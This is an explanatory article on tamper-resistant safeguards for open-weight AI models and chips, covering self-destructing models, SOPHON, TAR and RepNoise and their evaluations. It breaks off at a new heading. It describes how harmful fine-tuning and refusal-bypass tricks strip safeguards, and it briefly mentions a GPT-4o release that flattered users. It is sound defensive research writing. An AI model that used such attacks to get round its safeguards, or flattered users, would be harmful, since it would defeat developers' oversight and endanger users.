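# Machine learning models and chips that disable themselves when tampered with

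## What it means for a model to detect tampering and disable itself

Some machine learning models and computer chips are designed to stop working, or at least become useless for harm, when someone alters them against their maker's intent. Models are usually altered by retraining, in which someone trains a published model further until it helps with things its developer taught it to refuse. Tampering with a chip means opening its package, changing the software that controls it, or running it without permission. The idea comes from secure hardware, where devices that erase their own secret keys during a break-in are ordinary commercial products. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) proposed something similar for AI models and introduced the term "self-destructing models". However, a model is very different from a secure hardware device, and much of what follows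 depends on that difference.

### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. To produce text, a program combines the weights with a numerical version of the user's words and repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment.

Training sets the numbers. At each step the training program runs the model on some examples and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the model's outputs are far from the desired ones and small when they are close. Then it computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The program nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and η for a small step size, one step is

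θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where ∇L(θ) is the gradient. People often picture a landscape in which position stands for the weights and height for the loss. Training walks downhill, and the gradient is the slope underfoot.

Fine-tuning continues the same training process from a finished model, using a smaller set of examples. It takes little compute because the most compute-intensive learning has already happened. Henderson and colleagues call this adaptability, often from only a few examples, a defining capability of large pretrained models, and it is why people want the weights. The process works the same way whether the examples come from a medical textbook or from harmful material.

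Developers use fine-tuning for safety too. After a long first phase of training on enormous quantities of text, they train the model on examples of declining dangerous requests. This mostly changes what the model does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) points to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in the first phase, and that removing it afterwards is hard. Anyone who holds the weights can therefore use further training to reverse the refusal behaviour. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises a growing literature showing that safety behaviour added by fine-tuning is shallow and takes few resources to reverse once the weights are available.

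None of this matters much while the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download, copy and change), because existing copies would stay in use. That model had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Open-weight models are also capable. Estimates of how far the best of them trail the best closed models range from several months, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to about a year, in the *International AI Safety Report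 2026* (2026).

This is why researchers are interested in safeguards that go deeper than refusal. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, and that a practical defence can only make harmful fine-tuning onerous. Henderson and colleagues similarly want an adversary to need so much data or computation that starting from the published model is no better than starting from scratch. Even a perfect defence of this sort leaves the adversary free to train a new model, which is expensive if the model is large but may not be if it is small.

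### Three terms from secure hardware

According to Smith's encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (2011), engineers who build devices to protect against tampering tend to regard "tamper-proof", a word marketing departments like, as an aspiration, and talk instead about resistance, detection, response and evidence. NIST's *FIPS 140-3* (2009), a since-retired draft of the US government standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, defines most of these four terms, and the definitions apply to AI with little change.

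A *tamper-resistant* device is difficult or costly to tamper with, for example because it has a hard casing. A *tamper-evident* device keeps a visible or otherwise detectable trace of the attempt, and the standard example is a seal that must be broken to remove the cover. *Tamper response* is the automatic action a device takes when it detects an attempt, typically erasing its secrets (zeroization). Tamper evidence is useful only if someone inspects the device, whereas tamper response works without an inspection but requires a working sensor and power at the moment of the attack.

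NIST arranged these in ascending levels. At Level 2 of the draft, a device needs seals or pick-resistant locks. At Level 3, it may have circuitry that erases its unencrypted keys when someone opens a cover. At Level 4, detection covers the whole device, so drilling in from any side should trigger the erasure. AMD's *Physical Security*, a primer on the version of the standard now in force, describes similar levels, with immediate erasure on detection at Level 3 and sensing across the entire enclosure at Level 4.

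One example is the IBM 4769, a server card that handles cryptographic keys. Each card leaves the factory with a device key in battery-backed memory, which it uses to sign test messages confirming that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual that if "tampering or accident" triggers any of the sensors, the card erases everything in the protected memory, including the device key. Without that key, the card can never operate again. Removing the batteries has the same effect, so much of the manual's guidance is about keeping the card in its original packaging, at the right temperature, and with fresh coin cells.

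### Four questions to ask of any design

A tamper-response mechanism can be described by what it senses, what sets it off, what it then does, and who can undo it. Thales' Luna 7, a security module comparable to IBM's, differs from it on the last two, according to Thales' *Security in Operation* and the trigger points in its *HSM Alarm Codes*.

| | IBM 4769 | Thales Luna 7 |
|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Physical intrusion, temperature, voltage, battery power | Opened chassis, removal of the card, temperature, voltage, battery power |
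| What sets it off | Any tamper sensor, or loss of battery power | For example, an opened chassis, or a temperature above 88°C or below −40°C |
| What it does | Erases the protected memory, including the device key | Halts and locks; deletes its contents only if the owner has chosen that setting or the battery has failed |
| Who can undo it | Nobody | The module's security officer, who clears the alarm and, after a deletion, restores from backup |

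A device seldom senses exactly what its maker wants to detect. Both modules sense conditions such as heat, voltage, a missing battery or an open lid, which their designers treat as signs of an attack because attacks tend to produce them. But a broken air conditioner can also make a module overheat. The Thales alarm list includes a failed clock component and a "hard tamper" of indeterminate cause, and one of its warnings is that the module needs cooling "to avoid tampering", even though hot weather may be the only cause. AI models have a wider gap between what is measured and what the measurement is meant to indicate.

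### In the weights, in the software, or in the chip

A mechanism of this kind can sit in the weights themselves, in the software that runs them, or in the chip underneath.

Weights differ from the other cases because a weight file runs no code of its own. Most developers now distribute open models in a format called Safetensors. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as a short text header, which lists the file's contents, followed by raw numbers. Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models, designed the format so that a weight file could not execute anything, and PyTorch's *Safetensors* states that loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code. An older format, pickle, can run code when someone loads it, but Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* treats that as a danger to users. Safetensors is designed to keep such code out of weight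 files, and that would include a self-destruct program.

A trap in the weights therefore has to be passive, with no sensor and no moment of decision. Its designers can only choose the weights so that certain later changes turn out badly for the person who makes them. Henderson and colleagues explain this with the landscape picture. They look for a starting point from which the way down to a useful task is easy, while the way down to a harmful task leads into a shallow hollow that is hard to leave. Despite the name "self-destructing", their models do not fall apart; the harmful task just becomes hard to learn. Later designs, the self-destructive language models, aim for a spot where the steps that lower the loss on harmful examples also wreck the model's general abilities. In every such design, the effect comes entirely from the fine-tuning, so nothing happens if nobody changes the weights.

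An IBM card that erases its key can't be used again. When harmful fine-tuning ruins a model, it ruins only one copy, and the person can try again with the original file, which is still on the disk or can be downloaded again. They have lost only some time and the money spent on computation. "Self-destruct" is therefore a slightly misleading name for a trap in the weights. Such a trap can only add time and expense to each attempt, so its value depends on how much it adds and how many attempts someone is willing to make.

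Detection fits more naturally in the program that loads the model, which runs code and can therefore compute a fingerprint of the weight file, compare it with the expected one, and refuse to start if they differ. But whoever downloads an open-weight model also chooses the program that runs it, and can choose one without the check. Henderson and colleagues give the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose safety filter users could delete. The UK AI Security Institute likewise describes safeguards of this type as trivial to disable, but still considers them useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and as something for other developers to build into their products. That seems right, since a hospital that wants to know whether someone has altered its model has good reason to leave the check on, even if someone who altered the model on purpose would remove it.

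The chip is the most promising place for a lasting response to tampering, because nobody can download another copy of it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module on data-centre AI chips that would block the chip from operating unless its firmware was valid and, where the rules required a licence, the licence was up to date. CNAS uses "tamper-evident" as hardware engineers do, for chips on which a tampering attempt leaves an indelible mark, and thinks this could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. It also concedes that today's commercial versions are not typically designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the hardware. A check on firmware and licences controls who may run the chip and with what software, but does not by itself stop someone from running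 a harmful model on a properly licensed chip.

Designers can combine protections in the model and the chip. Casper and colleagues discuss hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure chips so that it cannot run on any others. They expect it to help only in niche applications and note that a model locked this way is no longer open-weight in the usual sense, since users cannot run it independently.

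### Missed breaches and false triggers

Any such mechanism can fail in two ways. A *missed breach* is tampering that succeeds without setting off the response. Security seals, Smith's example of tamper evidence, are prone to this error because they are often easy to defeat. A *false trigger* happens when legitimate use or an accident sets off the disabling response, as when an IBM card gets too hot in storage and erases its key.

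For a given sensor, reducing missed attacks tends to increase false alarms. A lower temperature threshold catches more attacks but also triggers more false alarms in hot weather. A designer can soften this tradeoff by making the response milder. Thales modules respond to small departures from the normal temperature or voltage with a warning that clears itself, and halt only for large ones. IBM chooses a harsher response, which is defensible for a device that guards keys because an owner can replace a disabled card but can't make a stolen key secret again.

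A trap built into a model's weights has no separate sensor to adjust. It can respond only to changes in the numbers, which don't show why someone made them. Harmless and harmful changes also overlap in their effects. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which benign fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that were relatively safe as released. A trap designed to spring on every change that weakens safety may therefore catch many honest users, and one designed to spare them will probably let some harmful changes through.

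A missed breach also does more harm than a false trigger. A false trigger in the weights ruins an honest developer's training run and may leave them unsure what went wrong, but the original file survives. A missed breach is much harder to contain, because one person who succeeds can publish the result for everybody else. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards.

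Missed breaches are also hard to count before release. The Singapore Consensus says worst-case assessments of open-weight models should cover what the models can do after malicious fine-tuning, yet as of March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release. Its developer, OpenAI, found that the maliciously fine-tuned versions did not reach its high-capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that result but says it is still uncertain how well these safeguards work against real attacks, because their robustness remains difficult to evaluate reliably. Henderson and colleagues had already warned of over-confidence in their own mechanism. A developer that trusts a mechanism that fails may release a model it would otherwise have withheld, and it cannot then recall the copies.

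## The first self-destructing models: blocking a chosen task

Henderson and colleagues presented their self-destructing models at a workshop in 2022 and published the full paper in August 2023. In 2024, a team at Zhejiang University and Ant Group applied much the same idea to image models with a system called SOPHON. Both are now dated, since the language model in the 2022 experiment was tiny even by the standards of the time and SOPHON was not tested on language models. They still matter because later designs kept their central technique of simulating the attack while training the model.

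### What counts as blocking a task

Henderson and colleagues call the problem task blocking. A developer picks a harmful task in advance and trains a model that is hard to adapt to that task but still good at the tasks the developer wants. They measure this difficulty by comparing the released model with a network of the same architecture trained on the harmful task from random weights. Anyone can train such a network, so the released model helps an adversary only to the extent that it does better than this baseline.

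Suppose the adversary has a set D of n examples of the harmful task. Let θ be the released weights, θᵣ a set of random weights, f a way of fine-tuning, and M the score on the harmful task afterwards. In slightly simplified notation, the data-cost measure is

Eₙ(θ) = max M(f(θ, D)) − max M(f(θᵣ, D))

where each maximum is over the ways of fine-tuning that the adversary can afford to try. It is the best score the adversary can reach from the released model, minus the best score from a random start with the same data. Henderson and colleagues average this over several values of n, and blocking succeeds if the average is zero or less. The maximum is what makes this a demanding test, since a defence that holds against most fine-tuning runs but gives way to one of them gets no credit for the rest.

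In this example with invented numbers, the harmful task is a yes-or-no classification, and each score is the percentage of correct answers after the adversary's best attempt.

| Examples the adversary has | Random start | Ordinary model | Blocked model | Head start, ordinary | Head start, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55 | 70 | 56 | +15 | +1 |
| 100 | 60 | 78 | 59 | +18 | −1 |
| 500 | 72 | 84 | 69 | +12 | −3 |
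| Average | | | | +15 | −1 |

The ordinary model gives the adversary a head start of 15 points. The blocked model gives none on average, so it passes, although an adversary with only 20 examples would gain a point from it. The blocked model's accuracy still rises from 56% to 69% as the adversary uses more examples, because task blocking removes only the head start.

If examples are plentiful and easy to get, even a randomly initialized network may learn the task well, and starting from the released model then saves computation. For that case, Henderson and colleagues define a second measure, the computation needed to reach a given score from a random start minus the computation needed from the released model. They tested only the first measure, which is based on data, and left the second for future work.

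### Rehearsing the attack

The method in the self-destructing models paper is called meta-learned adversarial censoring, or MLAC. It adapts MAML, a 2017 algorithm that searches for starting weights from which a model will learn new tasks quickly. MLAC instead searches for weights from which one particular task is hard to learn. Chelsea Finn, who led the work on MAML, is also an author of the self-destructing models paper.

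The model has a large body, which turns text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, called the head, which turns those numbers into an answer. The wanted task and the harmful task each have their own head. Each round of training runs one loop inside another.

In the inner loop, the program copies the body and fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task for K steps, as an adversary would. It records how well the attack is going by measuring the copy's loss on harmful examples along the way; call these losses h₁ to h_K. In the outer loop, the program discards the copy and adjusts the original weights, using those losses and the loss d on the wanted task:

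θ ← θ − η∇(d − (h₁ + … + h_K)/K)

This is the ordinary training step with a different quantity in the brackets. Reducing that quantity lowers the loss on the wanted task and, because of the minus sign, raises the average loss of the imitated attack. The program takes the gradient at the starting weights, so it has to work backwards through the fine-tuning steps to calculate how slightly different starting weights would have changed the attack's result. Including the wanted task also keeps training from ruining the whole network, which would otherwise be the easiest way to make the attack fail.

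In each round, the program also updates the imitation adversary's head and learning rate (the size of its steps) so that the next attack does better. Henderson and colleagues also added a correction for tasks with two possible answers. The surest way to maximise the loss on such a task is to get every answer confidently wrong, but a model that does this has learned the task perfectly, and a user can get the right answers by swapping them. Before computing the loss, MLAC therefore lets the imitation adversary rescale its outputs, which would undo such a swap.

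### Hiding gender and keeping profession

Henderson and colleagues ran the experiment on a collection of professional biographies, each labelled with the subject's profession and gender. Identifying the profession was the wanted task, and identifying the gender was the blocked one. They describe this mainly as a demonstration, but it reflects a real concern that a state could use a similar classifier to pick out members of a religious or sexual minority from what people write.

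The researchers first had to make the blocked task harder. With pronouns left in, a randomly initialised model could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after only ten examples, so a pretrained model had almost no advantage to remove. They therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their". To save computation, they used BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's BERT language model.

After 50,000 steps of MLAC training, the researchers gave the model to simulated adversaries with between 20 and 200 labelled biographies. Each adversary had 50 trials to find the best way to fine-tune it, and the researchers repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and biographies. They made the test harder for their own method by letting the adversary use the full evaluation set to choose among its trials, which a real adversary with 200 examples could not do.

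At every dataset size, the blocked model did about as badly at identifying gender as a model with random weights. It still identified professions well, and did better than an ordinary BERT-tiny fine-tuned on a few examples. An older method, adversarial censoring, removes whatever information about gender a classifier can currently extract from the model. It is equivalent to MLAC without the inner loop and the correction for swapped answers. It had no visible effect on the adversary's final accuracy, so a model can evidently lose the information at release and still relearn it quickly.

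The length of the rehearsal strongly affected the results. With 16 steps in the inner loop, the blocked model came close to random performance, even though the adversaries in the final test could take up to 1,000 steps. This is perhaps the paper's most encouraging result, because no developer can rehearse attacks as long as those a determined person might carry out. The correction for swapped answers helped only modestly.

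Henderson and colleagues tested the blocked model thoroughly against ordinary fine-tuning, but left more advanced methods of adaptation to future work. They also trained the model directly to identify professions and then checked that it could. They acknowledged that they did not check whether an honest user could fine-tune it for something else. This is a large gap, since a major reason people want open weights is to adapt them to their own tasks.

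MLAC also needs examples of the harmful task, or something close to it, so a developer can block only the harms it has thought of. Henderson and colleagues compare this to red teaming, in which defenders play the attacker to find weaknesses, and propose using MLAC alongside restrictions on access. They leave it to the developer to decide which uses are harmful. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article for general readers, Peter Henderson described the setting as constrained and the research area as "extremely nascent". That description and the paper's warning about over-confidence seem fair, since the result covers one pair of tasks and one miniature model.

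### SOPHON

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) worked on nearly the same problem for image models, calling it non-fine-tunable learning. The system is named after a supercomputer that aliens use to sabotage technological progress on Earth in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

Deng and colleagues set two objectives. *Intactness* means that the model still performs well on its original task. *Non-fine-tunability* means that adapting it to a restricted task takes about as much effort as training a model for that task from scratch, or more. They were reacting to earlier work on non-transferable learning, which trains a model to perform badly on a chosen kind of data but doesn't account for later fine-tuning.

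The method alternates between two kinds of training. One simulates fine-tuning on the restricted task, with a range of learning rates and batch sizes, and changes the starting weights so that the simulated attempts go badly. The other trains the model normally on the original task to repair the damage. The aim, as in Henderson and colleagues' landscape picture, is to put the weights in a hollow that fine-tuning on the restricted task can hardly move them out of. Working backwards through the simulated fine-tuning exactly, as MLAC does, takes a lot of computation, so Deng and colleagues used an approximation that needs less but may be less accurate.

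Their more original contribution is a new loss. Let p be the probability that a classifier gives to the correct label. Training usually minimizes the loss −log p. Maximizing it instead makes the model worse, but this loss has no ceiling. Its gradient with respect to the model's output score for the correct label has size 1 − p, which grows as the model gets worse, so training tends to diverge. Deng and colleagues show several runs that diverged. They instead minimize −log(1 − p), whose gradient has size p. This shrinks to zero as the model approaches the intended failure, so training converges. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, later replaced MLAC's loss too, after finding that it disrupted only the first few steps of a simulated attack.

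An alternative loss in SOPHON trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all the labels. This loss needs no labelled examples, but it is less selective. If the restricted task is guessing people's race from photographs of faces, it blocks every classification of those faces, while −log(1 − p) can block the guessing of race and leave other uses of the photographs alone. For diffusion models, which produce images by predicting noise and removing it step by step, Deng and colleagues train the model to predict zero noise on restricted images, so that it removes nothing.

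The main test used an image classifier trained on ten easy categories of photographs and restricted its use on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-10 also has ten categories, so guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the last column measured after 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on the restricted task.

| Starting point | Original task, before fine-tuning | Restricted task, after fine-tuning |
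|---|---|---|
| Random weights | – | 62.7 |
| Unprotected model | 99.6 | 84.8 |
| Model with non-transferable learning | 90.2 | 84.4 |
| SOPHON model | 96.2 | 15.2 |

On the restricted task, the SOPHON model did barely better than guessing and far worse than a model trained from scratch. It lost about three points on its original task. Results were similar on four other image datasets and four other network architectures. The smallest network lost about four points on its original task and reached 18% on the restricted one, and Deng and colleagues suggest that larger models can more easily satisfy both objectives. A diffusion model restricted from producing faces had an error of 0.705 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch.

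### How far the protection held

Fine-tuning can use any of several common optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. With some of them, the SOPHON model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 began to rise late in the 20 epochs. Deng and colleagues continued those runs until accuracy levelled off. It reached 76% and 79% with two optimizers, and varied enormously between runs with a third. SOPHON's own simulation had used one of the optimizers that led to recovery, so unfamiliar optimizers can't fully explain the result. It may matter more that the simulated attempts were much shorter than the real ones.

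By Henderson and colleagues' data-cost measure, which assumes the adversary uses the best available method, SOPHON failed to block the task, because the recovered model was 10 to 13 points more accurate than one trained from scratch. The unprotected model's advantage was about 25 points at best, so SOPHON cut it roughly in half. Deng and colleagues correctly stress that recovery took 40 to 50 epochs, against three or four for training from scratch, and that the result was still worse than fine-tuning the unprotected model. Needing about ten times as much computation is not much of a deterrent on a network this small, but it might be on a very large one if the ratio held.

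The conference's reviewers raised a version of this objection in comments printed with the paper. They noted that an attacker will at worst have to train from scratch, so any improvement on that is a partial success for the attacker. They also thought it unclear how the results would carry over to fine-tuning methods that Deng and colleagues hadn't tried.

An independent test soon gave some reason for that doubt. *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (Hong, Xiang and Liu, 2025) compared SOPHON with four other methods on a shared benchmark. In their version of SOPHON, accuracy on the restricted images rose from 24.8% to 72.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on a small share of the data. Even without labels for the restricted images, accuracy recovered to as much as 56.7%. The protection also lowered accuracy on the original images to 69.5%, against 88.2% for a normally trained model. Hong and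 colleagues add that SOPHON needs an extremely high number of training epochs.

This comparison is a little unfair to SOPHON. Hong and colleagues used two collections of images with the same ten categories, so a model that can recognise a truck in one collection already has most of what it needs to recognise a truck in the other. Deng and colleagues designed SOPHON for cases where the restricted task can have different categories, which presumably makes it easier to damage one ability without the other. But harmful and harmless tasks often overlap. A model that is good at chemistry in general has much of what it needs for dangerous chemistry, and this case looks more like the benchmark than like Deng and colleagues' own tests.

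### Blocking tasks nobody has named

Like MLAC, SOPHON requires the developer to know the harm in advance, and it needs sample images from the restricted task. In *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call this unrealistic for a developer who can't see how people will use a released model, and they try to do without it. Early in training they select 70% of the model's weights, then train only those and freeze the rest. They publish all the weights but keep the selection secret. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes the frozen weights, which disturbs what the model has learned because the rest of the network depends on those weights staying fixed.

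The effect was broad but moderate. On TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights, full fine-tuning brought the average of nine scores on a standard set of language tasks to about 69% with normal training and about 60% with the secret selection. The protected model had started at about 42%, so an unauthorised user could still improve it a great deal. The method hinders fine-tuning for any task, including the harmless ones tested here. It hinders a hospital adapting the model to its records as much as someone adapting it for fraud, unless the developer gives the hospital the secret. Every honest user who wants to fine-tune the model must therefore ask for permission, which removes much of the benefit of open weights.

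## Safeguards trained against simulated tampering

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues extended MLAC's technique of rehearsing the attack to a much larger language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model with eight billion weights. They named their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). A few months earlier, a group led by Domenic Rosati of Dalhousie University had published RepNoise, which has the same goal but does not rehearse the attack. Both groups reported strong protection. A third team, which included Peter Henderson of the self-destructing models paper, then repeated both groups' tests and found that the protection often failed.

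Tamirisa and colleagues assume an adversary who has all of a model's weights but only a small fraction of the computation needed to train it from scratch. They call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores well on safety after a broad range of strong attacks. A model with random weights would meet that condition, so they also measure how much general ability the model keeps.

The main experiments test whether safeguards can stop a model from relearning expert knowledge relevant to weapons. The measure is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to dangerous information rather than the dangerous information itself, on the assumption that a model that lacks the former will also lack the latter. A well-protected model should score about 25%, the same as guessing.

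### How TAR works

Training begins with an ordinary safeguard, which needn't survive tampering. Each layer of a language model turns every word fragment into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. The initial safeguard, Random Mapping, assigns a fixed random list to each word fragment. It trains the model to produce activations close to those lists when reading text on the blocked subject, and trains it as usual on other text. For biosecurity, this alone lowered the WMDP score to 27.3%, but fine-tuning attacks raised it again to 61.6% on average.

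The second stage makes the safeguard harder to remove by simulating attacks, as MLAC does. In each of 750 rounds, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps, imitating one of a handful of adversaries. At intervals it tests the copy on text about the blocked subject that the simulated adversary hasn't used. From those tests it calculates a change to the original weights that would leave the attacked copy safer. It then calculates a second change that would preserve the model's performance on harmless text, and applies both.

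In slightly simplified notation, this stage looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ₁ · E[T(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over simulated attacks. T is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model is still safe. R is the retain loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. The retain loss is

R(θ) = L(θ) + ‖h(θ) − h(θ₀)‖²

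where L is the ordinary training loss on harmless text, h stands for the model's activations on that text, and θ₀ for the weights at the start of the second stage. The squared term penalises any drift in how the model processes harmless text, even if its predictions are still good.

The two parts of the objective conflict. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised λ₁ from 1 to 4 in the biosecurity experiment, protection improved, with the average score on the blocked subject after attacks falling from 39.9% to 35.2%, but accuracy on other subjects also fell, from 62.5% to 54.7%.

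MLAC works backwards through every step of the simulated attack, which is impractical with billions of weights. TAR instead approximates the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + Δ, ignoring that a different starting point would have led to a different Δ. It can then find the direction that would improve the attacked copy and move the original weights the same way. TAR also saves computation by treating several points along one simulated attack as separate attacks of different lengths.

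### Why TAR maximises entropy

MLAC maximises the adversary's loss, but this disrupted only the start of a simulated attack, probably because that loss has no upper limit. A very large loss at the first step is enough to raise the average over the whole attack, even if the adversary is doing well again by the end, and a real attacker cares only about the final result.

TAR's second stage therefore uses a different quantity, entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next word fragments. If fragment i has probability pᵢ, the entropy is

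H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Suppose there were only four possible fragments. A model that gave each a probability of 0.25 would have an entropy of 1.39, the maximum. A model that gave one of them 0.97 and the others 0.01 each would have an entropy of 0.17. Fine-tuning on dangerous text normally moves a model towards the second case, because it raises the probability of the fragment that actually comes next. TAR trains the starting weights so that the attacked model stays near the first case.

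Llama 3 chooses among 128,256 fragments, so its entropy can't exceed about 11.8. Because of this limit, very high entropy at the start of a simulated attack can't offset low entropy later, and the average is high only if entropy is high at nearly every step. Tamirisa and colleagues say they aim to "flatten the adversary's loss at a high value". SOPHON's alternative loss, which spreads a classifier's probability evenly over its labels, has much the same goal.

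In one biosecurity test, the model's entropy stayed near the maximum for about 200 steps of fine-tuning, roughly three times the length of the simulated attacks used in training. The adversary's loss remained high for all 1,000 steps. The same attack overcame an older safeguard in fewer than 20 steps. Training against longer simulated attacks also made the protection last longer, as Henderson and colleagues had found with MLAC.

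### Results on Llama-3-8B

The table gives accuracy in percent. "Other subjects" are the parts of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, that have little to do with the blocked subject. RMU, an earlier method of removing knowledge, also disrupts activations on dangerous text but doesn't train the model against simulated attacks.

| Blocked subject | Model | Other subjects | Blocked subject, before attack | Blocked subject, average after attack |
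|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Biosecurity | RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| Biosecurity | TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | Undefended | 68.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| Chemical security | TAR | 56.5 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | Undefended | 68.2 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The biosecurity average covers 26 fine-tuning attacks, and the other two cover 24 each. Before any attack, RMU lowered the biosecurity score about as far as TAR did, but fine-tuning reversed nearly all of that reduction. With TAR, the average recovered only to about ten points above chance, compared with 45 points for the undefended model. The simulated attacks used in TAR's training were far shorter and less varied than those in the final test, so the protection extended beyond the attacks it was trained against.

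The safeguard also lowered accuracy on other subjects by 12.6 points in the biosecurity experiment. Guessing would get a quarter of the answers right, so the model lost about 30% of its advantage over chance. Few developers would accept this loss in a model that has to compete with unprotected ones.

The biosecurity average also combines very different results. In 18 of the 26 attacks, the score ended at 30% or below, so TAR resisted them almost completely. In two it ended at 43% and 44%, and in the other six it was between 52% and 68%. The highest score was within three points of the undefended model's. It came from parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a very common technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones.

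*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), the third team's paper, criticises TAR's use of an average. The first version of the TAR paper counted 28 adversaries for biosecurity. Twenty of them fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings, and only two used the parameter-efficient technique that worked best. The average depends on how many variants of each attack the researchers include, so adding variants of an attack that fails would improve it without making the model safer. Henderson and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by counting only the adversary's best attempt, which gives TAR a biosecurity result of 68% rather than the average of 35.2%.

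Tamirisa and colleagues think developers could easily fix such weaknesses by adding the relevant attacks to those simulated in training, and they have some evidence. A two-part attack had broken earlier versions of TAR. When they added a similar attack to the training, the average score after the two-part attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. But this also shows how much the protection depends on which attacks the developer simulates before release, and an adversary can choose a method after that.

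TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. The researchers replaced the entropy loss with one that rewards the model for still favoring refusals over harmful answers after an attack. After fine-tuning, tricks to get around refusals succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary Llama model. Before fine-tuning, they succeeded more often on the TAR model (31.4%) than on the ordinary one (14.7%), and the TAR model's conversation score was lower, at 6.3 out of 10 compared with 8.1. TAR may preserve refusals less well because a model that refuses still has the underlying knowledge, so an adversary has less to rebuild.

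### RepNoise

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) considered that simulating tampering during training takes too much computation for large language models. Ordinary safety training mostly leaves harmful abilities in place, so their method, RepNoise, tries to remove the information underlying those abilities. An adversary would then have to teach them to the model from scratch.

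It trains the model on a loss with three parts:

L_harmless + α·N − β·L_harmful

The first part is the ordinary loss on harmless text, which preserves the model's general abilities. The last part makes the model worse at producing harmful answers. N measures how far the model's activations on harmful text are from random noise, and α and β set the weights of the two added parts. If the activations were pure noise, they would carry no information about the text that later layers could use to build an answer. Random Mapping, the first stage of TAR, uses a similar idea.

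Rosati and colleagues list four conditions for calling a model immunised. Harmful fine-tuning should take as many steps as possible, and the model should keep its existing abilities. The protection should extend to harmful examples that the developer didn't use, and honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model for harmless tasks. Henderson and colleagues had not tested the last condition.

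In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older Meta model, to answer harmful questions. An automatic classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1. The ordinary model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, depending on the strength of the attack, while the RepNoise model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13. The RepNoise model scored 0.45 on MMLU, against 0.46 for the original, and learned five harmless writing tasks as well as the original did. When the researchers left whole categories of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, out of the RepNoise training, attacks using those categories still produced harmfulness scores no higher than 0.14.

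The noise was essential. With only the other two parts of the loss, the score after an attack ranged from 0.26 to 0.77. Training without the noise changed mainly the last few layers of the model, whereas RepNoise changed all of them. When Rosati and colleagues kept the earliest layers fixed during RepNoise training, the protection disappeared. They concluded that a safeguard has to go deep into the network to last.

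They also reported that stronger attacks or a modest change of data could defeat RepNoise. A model protected with one collection of harmful questions was not protected against fine-tuning on a different collection. This is a serious weakness because a developer has little reason to expect an adversary to use similar examples. In Tamirisa and colleagues' comparison, the RepNoise model did no better after fine-tuning than the model with ordinary refusal training, although the two came from different generations of Llama.

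### Repeating the tests

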